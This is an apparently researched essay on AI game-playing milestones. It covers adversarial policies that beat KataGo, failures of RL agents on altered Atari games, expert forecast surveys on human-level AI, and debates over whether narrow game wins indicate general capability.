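The best defence of using games is that they allow exact comparison. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, recommended chess as a way to measure how far AI still had to go, because the rating system for tournament players could also rate machines. Wu could measure a 50-fold reduction in computation because his program, KataGo, and Facebook's could play each other under the same rules. Translation researchers had no such test, and claims of human parity depended on the choice of judges. Go strength is a poor measure of other abilities, but measuring it precisely lets researchers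 tell which training methods work better.

McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. For government funders, publicity about chess could be a problem. He recalled an official at DARPA, the American military research agency, who asked that a student working on chess not mention the agency's support in his dissertation. This difference may help explain why companies, which had more use for publicity, built Deep Blue, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five.

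### The turn to language models

Around 2020 the largest computing budgets moved to language models, which learn by predicting text. The design behind them had taken little computing to develop. OpenAI estimated that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and that AlphaGo Zero used nearly 20,000 times as much the same year.

OpenAI had also argued that a company with enough customers could afford far more chips, because most neural-network computing in 2018 went into running finished systems for users rather than training new ones. Few customers would pay for a program that only plays Go, but a language model can do paid work for millions of people.

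After games, DeepMind turned first to science. Hassabis writes that the victory in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for the company's "real goal" of speeding up scientific discovery, and this led to AlphaFold. He calls DeepMind's scientific models impressive but highly specialised, and argues that the largest breakthroughs need general systems that can connect different subjects. DeepMind built its Gemini family of general models to handle text, images, audio, video and code.

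The methods developed for games remained useful. AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He was looking back after ten years, and as head of the company, so his account probably makes the path from games to general systems look more planned than it was.

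## Tests of winning systems under changed conditions

A match against a champion tests a system on the exact game it trained for, against a person playing in the usual way. It does not show whether the system would play as well against someone looking for its flaws, or if the game changed slightly. Later experiments tested both, and the systems did much worse.

### The attack on KataGo

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat a particular opponent by finding its weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained two against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, so the method could work on any program an attacker can run a copy of.

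The training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, except that the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker's network began with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so it first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

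The first attacker exploited a scoring technicality. It left stray stones inside territory that KataGo had effectively won, and KataGo passed as if the game were over. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so the attacker won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the team stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the same attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

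The second attacker found a real flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group, but KataGo fails to do so in time and loses the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

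The attacker ran 600 simulations per move, and its win rate depended on how deeply KataGo searched:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be luck, since each covers only 50 games, but the fall from 97% is too large to be luck. Deeper search therefore helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans in ordinary play with 4,096 simulations.

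Most amateurs can beat the attacker, so skill at ordinary Go does not explain its wins over KataGo. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so adding rating gaps would place those amateurs far above KataGo, which is absurd. Grace's argument for 2017 also adds rating gaps, but this is much safer there because all the opponents were playing ordinary Go.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more strong programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals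 had been using KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring-shaped groups of stones that an attacking program had exploited. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

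Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail for large groups. The team therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained attackers against all the defended programs:

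| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these attacks were variations on the ring. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The rule against repeating a board position then stopped it from recapturing.

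The attack on the transformer took nearly five times as much computation as training the program itself, which makes it seem less impressive. But the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games against this one, and a strategy that loses to amateurs should win none. The type of network is therefore probably not the main cause of the flaw, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against an equal opponent is unlikely to explore strange positions.

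The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096 simulations. But this defence weakened ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

Recent results from other games are similar. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training programs for a two-player game, including a league of opponents like AlphaStar's. The league made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat every program more than half the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that, in a digital card game, programs that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 percentage points apart against an attacker trained to beat them. That figure comes from one training run per program, so it is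 only suggestive.

### Average and worst-case performance

A high average can hide a flaw that few opponents know about. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary strong players and 10% against people who know the ring trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, KataGo wins

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 98%

of its games. If half of them know it, the figure is about 55%. The worst case is 10% in both situations.

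KataGo is far better than any person in ordinary play, and the matches of the 2010s support only the claim that programs were superhuman under those conditions. Because the rules of Go allow the ring trick, programs are probably not superhuman in a match where the human has studied the program's flaws and the program cannot learn during the match. A LessWrong post whose discussion Tseng and colleagues cite concludes more broadly that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, which is misleading about ordinary play. AlphaGo never faced an attack of this kind, but another team trained an attacker that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 simulations per move.

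A human champion's worst case is hard to compare with a program's, because nobody can play millions of games against a fixed copy of Ke Jie to find his weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues get around this with a standard they call human robustness. A program fails if there is a point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better, without hindsight. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur can find the saving move almost every time.

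The bound on Cepheus's losses at poker covers every possible opponent. Go programs have no comparable bound, so a failed attack does not show that a program is safe, although a successful one shows how badly it can do.

### Small changes to familiar games

Some systems of the 2010s were narrow by design, such as the Super Smash Bros. program that trained with a single character. Others played a whole game but only one version of it, so a good score could come from skill at the game or from habits that suited that version.

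*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) trained A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, on the normal layout of Breakout, then scored it on altered layouts without further training. It compared A3C with the paper's own system, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans backwards from a target reward.

| Version of Breakout | A3C | Schema Network |
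|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that move when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C did much worse on every altered version, but how much the changes hurt it is unknown because its score on the standard game is missing. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, about an hour of play at the Atari's normal speed and a tiny fraction of DQN's training, so it may have been weak at the standard game too. Kansky and colleagues say that people have no trouble with such changes, but they did not test any people.

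Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured human performance. They altered Atari games, mostly to make them easier, by changing values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

Agents trained on Pong play worse when the game is made easier in a way that a person watching the ball would hardly notice. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so agents learn to rely on its position as a guide to the ball's height. The altered version keeps that paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent, so its position is no longer a good guide.

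The human comparison had 128 participants by one count in the paper and 134 by another, with at least eight per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and noticeably worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did even worse.

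This contrast between people and agents is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Blüml and colleagues chose versions on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well. People also played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from extra practice. Neither point explains why an agent would get worse at crossing a road when the road is empty.

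Even after these losses, IMPALA's average score across a larger set of altered games stayed above the human reference. That reference was modest, like the ones that made earlier Atari results look superhuman. But the result shows that an agent can lose much of its skill and still outscore a competent person.

### How much varied training helps

People's scores also fell under unusual conditions, both on Ms. Pac-Man and on Jia and Liang's misleading reading passages, but the machines' scores fell considerably more. People bring decades of experience with objects, walls and other games, while an Atari agent has usually trained on only one game. The comparison therefore reflects differences in experience as well as in the ability to learn, and an agent with more varied experience might do better.

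Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) showed in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* how little an agent can learn without variety. They built 16 games whose levels a program generates at random. Agents that always met the levels in the same order, roughly as in Atari games, got through the first several levels in most games. Randomizing the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about playing new levels.

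An earlier experiment measured how much variety an agent needs. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new ones:

| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
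|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

An agent trained on 100 levels of a game failed a third of new levels, despite near-perfect success on the levels it had trained on. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between its success rates on training and new levels practically disappeared. In a maze game, a gap of 12 percentage points remained with 16,000 training levels but disappeared with 128,000. Much of the narrowness of game agents may therefore come from how people trained them rather than from a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

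But the new CoinRun levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they differed only in ways the designers had already built in. The attacks on KataGo came from outside its training, and nine rounds of more varied training did not prepare it for the next attacker. Nobody knows how far varied training would protect an agent against changes its designers had not thought of.

A more ambitious approach is to train one system on many games. *Game-TARS* (2025) tested a general game-playing agent on four web games it had never seen, and reports that it came close to or beat people on most of them. The people were also new to the games, and the agent's makers ran the test, so this is evidence of broader skill but not of superhuman play.

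Specialist systems still have an advantage in fast games. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning came first in 14 of 16 Atari games against general models that handle images and text. The survey also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of 100 generated minigames when the game paused for it to think, but 9% in real time, so speed seems to have held the model back more than unfamiliarity did.

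## Timelines and expert forecasts

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Match results and test scores show how well a machine performed on a given date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
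| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses ratings to date how long chess programs took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. The period starts in 1957, when a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program at about 800 Elo points, a typical beginner's rating. Moravec gave no source for that figure. The period ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2,851. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory because winning a short match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. The 2006 date is approximate because Rybka's rating came from a list for programs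 and Kasparov's from games against people.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing in checkers to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. It cites a reported rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw the program as part of the evidence for its strength, but that tells us little about how well it played. A history by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, is more useful because it says that Samuel's program easily beat novices. The paper's end date is the year Chinook took the title by default. A safer choice would be 1997, when Chinook's rating was well above any human's, which would make the crossing about 41 years.

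Grace found only informed guesses about how well early Go programs played. The first was written in 1968, and by 1987 programs were apparently better than beginners, so progress from beginner level to superhuman play took somewhere between 30 and 49 years. It may have taken as long as it did in chess.

The StarCraft dates are the most doubtful. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1998, when the game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs told him privately that a program could have beaten a new player even then. He dates the end to December 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have ranked 13th in that year's professional circuit. Korzekwa labels this end point "superhuman" in his table, but claims in the text only that AlphaStar was at "a broadly high professional level".

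A year earlier, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) had mostly agreed with critics who attributed AlphaStar's wins to inhuman speed and accuracy. The two dates also belong to different games, the original StarCraft and StarCraft II. Under the stricter limits of 2019, AlphaStar still ranked below the best players. The evidence therefore suggests that the crossing had taken more than 20 years and was not finished.

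The three-year figure for ImageNet is based on a weak baseline. With the stronger baseline, which models matched only in 2020, it would be eight years. AI Impacts estimates that image-recognition systems took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, whereas chess programs played at about beginner level almost from the start. Image recognition was therefore less of an exception than it appears in the table.

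The chess ratings show no sign that programs either stalled at the level of the best humans or leapt past it. The ratings rose from about 800 to 2,902 in 49 years, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. The first figure relies on Moravec's unsourced graph.

### Whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought such a victory was at least a decade away. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match against Lee Sedol, names one such expert, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Brundage knew of no systematic poll of experts.

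Other people had expected superhuman Go sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass the best humans in four years, which was two years too early if they first did so in 2017. In 2015 Michael Bowling, one of the creators of the poker program Cepheus, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

Go programs improved a lot in the years before AlphaGo. The best played at about amateur first dan in 2010, and in 2011 Zen reached fifth dan, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists. Progress then slowed for a few years and picked up again when programmers added neural networks. A Facebook program gained two or three ranks within months to reach a solid fifth dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly ranked as seventh dan in January 2016.

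Brundage argues that AlphaGo's lead over these programs came partly from greater resources. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook, and on a single GPU it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because by his own figures Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs, while AlphaGo needed only eight to play about as well as Fan Hui, a professional.

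Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, accepts that AlphaGo contained little new technology but says that it "broke trends on Go performance", in a passage reproduced on Issa Rice's wiki (*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). Whether it did depends on what the trend was and how large a departure from it counts as a break.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in progress by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as substantial. It studied 38 technological trends and found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them, though it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps. Nuclear weapons were a jump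 of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive.

Of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), only two were about AI, and neither contained a substantial jump. One was the rating of the best chess program, for which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. The other was the ImageNet error rate, which had only two years of earlier data when AlexNet arrived. Go was not among the trends. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has not investigated the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with the same system.

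By this measure, AlphaGo would be a substantial jump only if the earlier trend pointed to the mid-2020s or later. Coulom's guess did, but Yamashita's calculation pointed to 2015. Progress slowed after 2011, so a later calculation would have given a later date, though Brundage doubts it would have been ten years later. He thinks AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, which seems about right.

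AlphaGo's progress after the Fan Hui match was more unusual. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan at about 3,140 and Master, which appeared 15 months later, at 4,858. Chess programs would have taken about 40 years to gain that much at their average pace. DeepMind's scale probably exaggerates gaps between versions of the same program, but even half that gain would be a large change of pace. AI Impacts' study suggests this pattern is common, since a sharp change in the rate of progress coincided with a jump in 14 of the 15 trends that had one.

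### The 2016 survey and its forecasts for games

The claim that Go was a decade away came from scattered remarks by a few people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a more systematic survey of forecasts from May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied.

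The survey asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, with each question going to a random group of at least 24 people. The respondents gave probabilities for different dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast. These are the forecasts for games with a demanding human standard:

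| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 3 years (2019) | Not met by 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (around the end of 2019) | Arguably met in 2019, but never tested |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years (2022) | Not demonstrated by 2022 |
| Outperform professional games testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | Met in 2020 on the 57 standard games |
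| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (around 2034) | Not yet due |

In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The respondents expected AI to master it before any other game on the list, and there was already a regular competition for programs, but none had surpassed the best human players by the forecast date. The game may be harder for machines than it looks, because a small change in a shot can make a tower fall quite differently, and the milestone requires new levels, so a program can't simply memorise good shots.

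The poker forecast was good if Pluribus's wins in 2019 count. But no program has entered the World Series of Poker, whose tournaments require different skills from the cash-game format Pluribus played. The forecast's wording is also loose, because a player who is far from the best can win a tournament by luck.

AlphaStar came close to meeting the StarCraft milestone in 2019 but fell short. The respondents would have been four years too pessimistic if judged by Korzekwa's end date of 2018, but they were too optimistic by the survey's wording.

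The respondents were clearly too pessimistic about Atari. Agent57 reached the milestone in the 57 standard games about five years early. The milestone covers all Atari games, of which there are more than 57, but the standard set is a reasonable substitute. Beating a games tester is also the easiest standard in the table.

The forecast for the Go milestone shows how much the respondents thought success depended on practice. They had just seen AlphaGo beat Lee, yet they expected it to take nearly 18 more years for a program to win after training on only as many games as a human plays. The survey question used an estimate of 50,000 games for Lee's lifetime. AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run used about 100 times as many, and none of the superhuman Go programs described here learned from as few games as Lee.

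If forecasts like these are well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive by their 50% dates. Four of the five dates have passed, and AI met two of those four milestones if Pluribus counts. The count falls to one if the poker milestone requires a real tournament, and rises to three if both Pluribus and AlphaStar count. In any case, four milestones are far too few to judge the forecasters.

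Grace and colleagues describe the milestones in their main chart as human expert or professional performance, but the full definitions use varied standards. The standard is the median clothing-store employee for folding laundry, a typical human for transcribing speech, and an amateur fluent in both languages for translation. A machine could meet all three without being better than the best person at anything, so a count of "human-level" milestones can't be read as a count of superhuman systems.

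### Forecasts of human-level AI

The same survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is far more demanding than competence across many tasks. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of meeting it within 45 years, or by 2061.

A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away. Since jobs are made up of tasks, full automation should presumably come no later than high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply, but its forecast date was 77 years later. The respondents may have thought whole jobs were harder to automate than a list of tasks, or may have considered laws and customs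 that the question did not mention.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some people gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, while others gave the chance that it would exist within a fixed number of years. Both questions concern the same underlying belief, but people who answered the first expected high-level machine intelligence about 29% sooner, after adjusting for region, experience and other factors. In the statistical analysis, the first form lowered the logarithm of the forecast time by 0.34, and e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

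The low response rate is a less obvious problem, because people with strong views about AI may be more likely to answer. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues did not mention the subject in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations. But neither experience nor citations predicted the forecasts, so these differences probably did little to bias the results. The researchers could not check whether non-respondents had different opinions about AI.

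Forecasts differed much more by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The overall forecast therefore depends heavily on who replies, and a single date doesn't show how much respondents disagreed.

Other surveys used different definitions:

| Survey | When | Definition of human-level AI | 50% date |
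|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Does most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | Does most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for roboticists |
| Horowitz and colleagues | 2019 | Does every or almost every task that humans can do | 2060 |

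*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used nearly the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. Comparing their results suggests that experts became more cautious during the years of AlexNet and AlphaGo, but the two surveys polled different people. Only 29 of the 170 respondents in the earlier survey were leading AI experts by citations, and some of the others specialised in building general intelligence. Walsh had expected researchers outside that speciality to give later dates.

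Grace and colleagues point out that Walsh's dates are close to their own and take this as a sign that their result holds for other kinds of AI expert. They call his question almost identical to theirs, but his definition is much less demanding. His respondents would presumably have given later dates under Grace and colleagues' definition, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

The 2019 survey is the better guide to whether victories at games changed experts' minds, because it came after the matches played by Libratus, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Pluribus. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz et al., 2022) found that researchers contacted for the first time had expectations about advanced AI similar to those of the 2016 respondents. Forecasts for several near-term milestones became earlier, so researchers had noticed progress, but on average it did not lead them to expect human-level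 AI much sooner.

The large change in forecasts came after ChatGPT brought language models to the public. Grace and a larger team repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied. Between the two surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task, moved from 2060 to 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which was still 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence.

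## Arguments from narrow wins to general capability

On average, the game victories of the 2010s hardly changed researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. Other people drew firmer but opposing conclusions from them. Some thought the winning systems' narrowness showed how far machines still were from general capability, meaning the competence of a single system across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others saw the wins as early signs that general systems were coming, perhaps quickly.

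### The argument that general capability was low

This argument has three premises:

1. Superhuman results appeared only where scoring was clear and practice was cheap.
2. Most human work lacks both.
3. Each winning system could do only the task it had trained for.

The conclusion is that general capability was still low.

The first premise fits the record well. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) puts Go in the easiest class of learning problems, because the whole board is visible, nothing is left to chance, and games are fast to simulate and easy to score. Go's only real difficulty is the number of possible moves. Later systems won games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves, but those games still had a clear score and a fast simulator. AlphaFold is a partial exception, because it learned from existing data instead of practice.

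Laboratories' choice of games explains why there were so many superhuman results in games better than it explains why there were so few elsewhere. Because laboratories chose games, results would have clustered there even if the same methods had worked on other problems. But companies also had strong commercial reasons to work on speech recognition and translation, and their systems at best matched particular groups of people under particular conditions. OpenAI worked hard on its robot hand, which failed to solve 80% of the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles.

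A less obvious bias is that superhuman performance can be shown only on tasks with a score that ranks systems against the best people. No such score exists for running a school, so no superhuman result could have appeared there, however capable machines were. This bias hardly matters for the 2010s, when no machine could run a school at all, but it matters more for recent systems.

The second premise is plausible, but it rests on examples, and nobody seems to have measured what share of work has a clear score. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but takes years to test. Wei also points out that people can make work easier to score, so the share with a clear score can grow. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, for example, but once someone has written good tests, a computer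 can check any number of attempts.

The third premise is true of the trained networks but less true of the methods used to train them. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered three board games, and MuZero's also handled Atari games, but engineers had to supply a simulator and train a new network for each game. A general training method doesn't expand what any one system can do, but it is relevant to forecasts because it shows that the next specialized system may be easy to make.

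The biggest gap in the argument is that its evidence comes only from superhuman systems. A system that did many things poorly, as language models were beginning to do by 2020, would never appear in a list of superhuman results. The premises therefore show that the superhuman systems were narrow, but showing that general capability was low everywhere requires more evidence.

### Performance and generality as separate scales

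*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, helps to fill the gap. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. Morris and colleagues rate a system on two scales. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The levels of performance are:

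- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Expert:** the 90th percentile
- **Virtuoso:** the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on this scheme. That is about right for March 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol but had not yet shown that it was better than every human. The most general systems of about 2024 reach only the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI". If that rating is right, general systems surely ranked no higher in 2019, so the conclusion that general capability was low in the 2010s was correct. This support comes from assessing the general systems themselves, which was not part of the argument from narrow wins.

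The scheme is crude about breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees instead. MuZero's method covered about 60 games and AlphaGo played only one, yet both would count as narrow. Google DeepMind has since called the scheme a first step. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of cognitive abilities that a general system should match, and says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people. The Atari researchers' comparison with a games tester had the same problem.

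### Chollet on buying skill with practice

François Chollet, then at Google, thought that superhuman scores measured the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the reason people admire chess champions. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could presumably have learned other things too. This inference depends on how people acquire skills, so it fails for a machine whose designers wrote the skill in or gave it as much practice as it needed.

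He illustrates this with a lookup table of situations and good responses to them. The program responds to a new situation by finding the most similar one in the table and copying its response. With unlimited data, such a program could handle any video game, but it could handle almost nothing unlike its examples. So designers can reach any level of skill by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or enough training data.

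Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task and level of skill matters, the core of his formula is

intelligence ~ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is the information it gets from practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at Go, one after 50,000 games and the other after 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero played roughly those numbers of games, but Lee also started with much more knowledge of the world, so the true ratio between their scores is unknown. The formula's terms come from algorithmic information theory and nobody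 can compute them exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

Game programs are more sophisticated than the lookup table suggests. AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run covered about 700 million positions, assuming 150 moves a game. That is less than a fifth of the possible lines of play over the next two moves by each player from a single position, so a table of everything it had seen would hardly ever contain the position on the board. AlphaGo Zero must have learned patterns that carry over to new positions. Chollet would call this local generalisation, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind, and the later attacks on Go programs support his view of its limits.

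*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. In practice, someone who needs a translation doesn't care how many sentences the translator has read. A system that became competent at thousands of tasks by training on huge amounts of data would be very capable but, by Chollet's definition, perhaps not very intelligent. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. His argument therefore undermines the inference from a win at Go to general learning ability, but it doesn't show that training data could never produce broad competence.

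### Marcus on built-in structure

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to it. Besides the rules and symmetries of Go, AlphaGo Zero had its tree search from the start, along with convolution, a network design that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the 17 people who built it already knew Go well, and one of them was Fan Hui.

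DeepMind's Atari program DQN was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, with no built-in game rules and no tree search. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure was partly why it played so well. He also suspects that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go, failed, and not reported it, but he offers no evidence.

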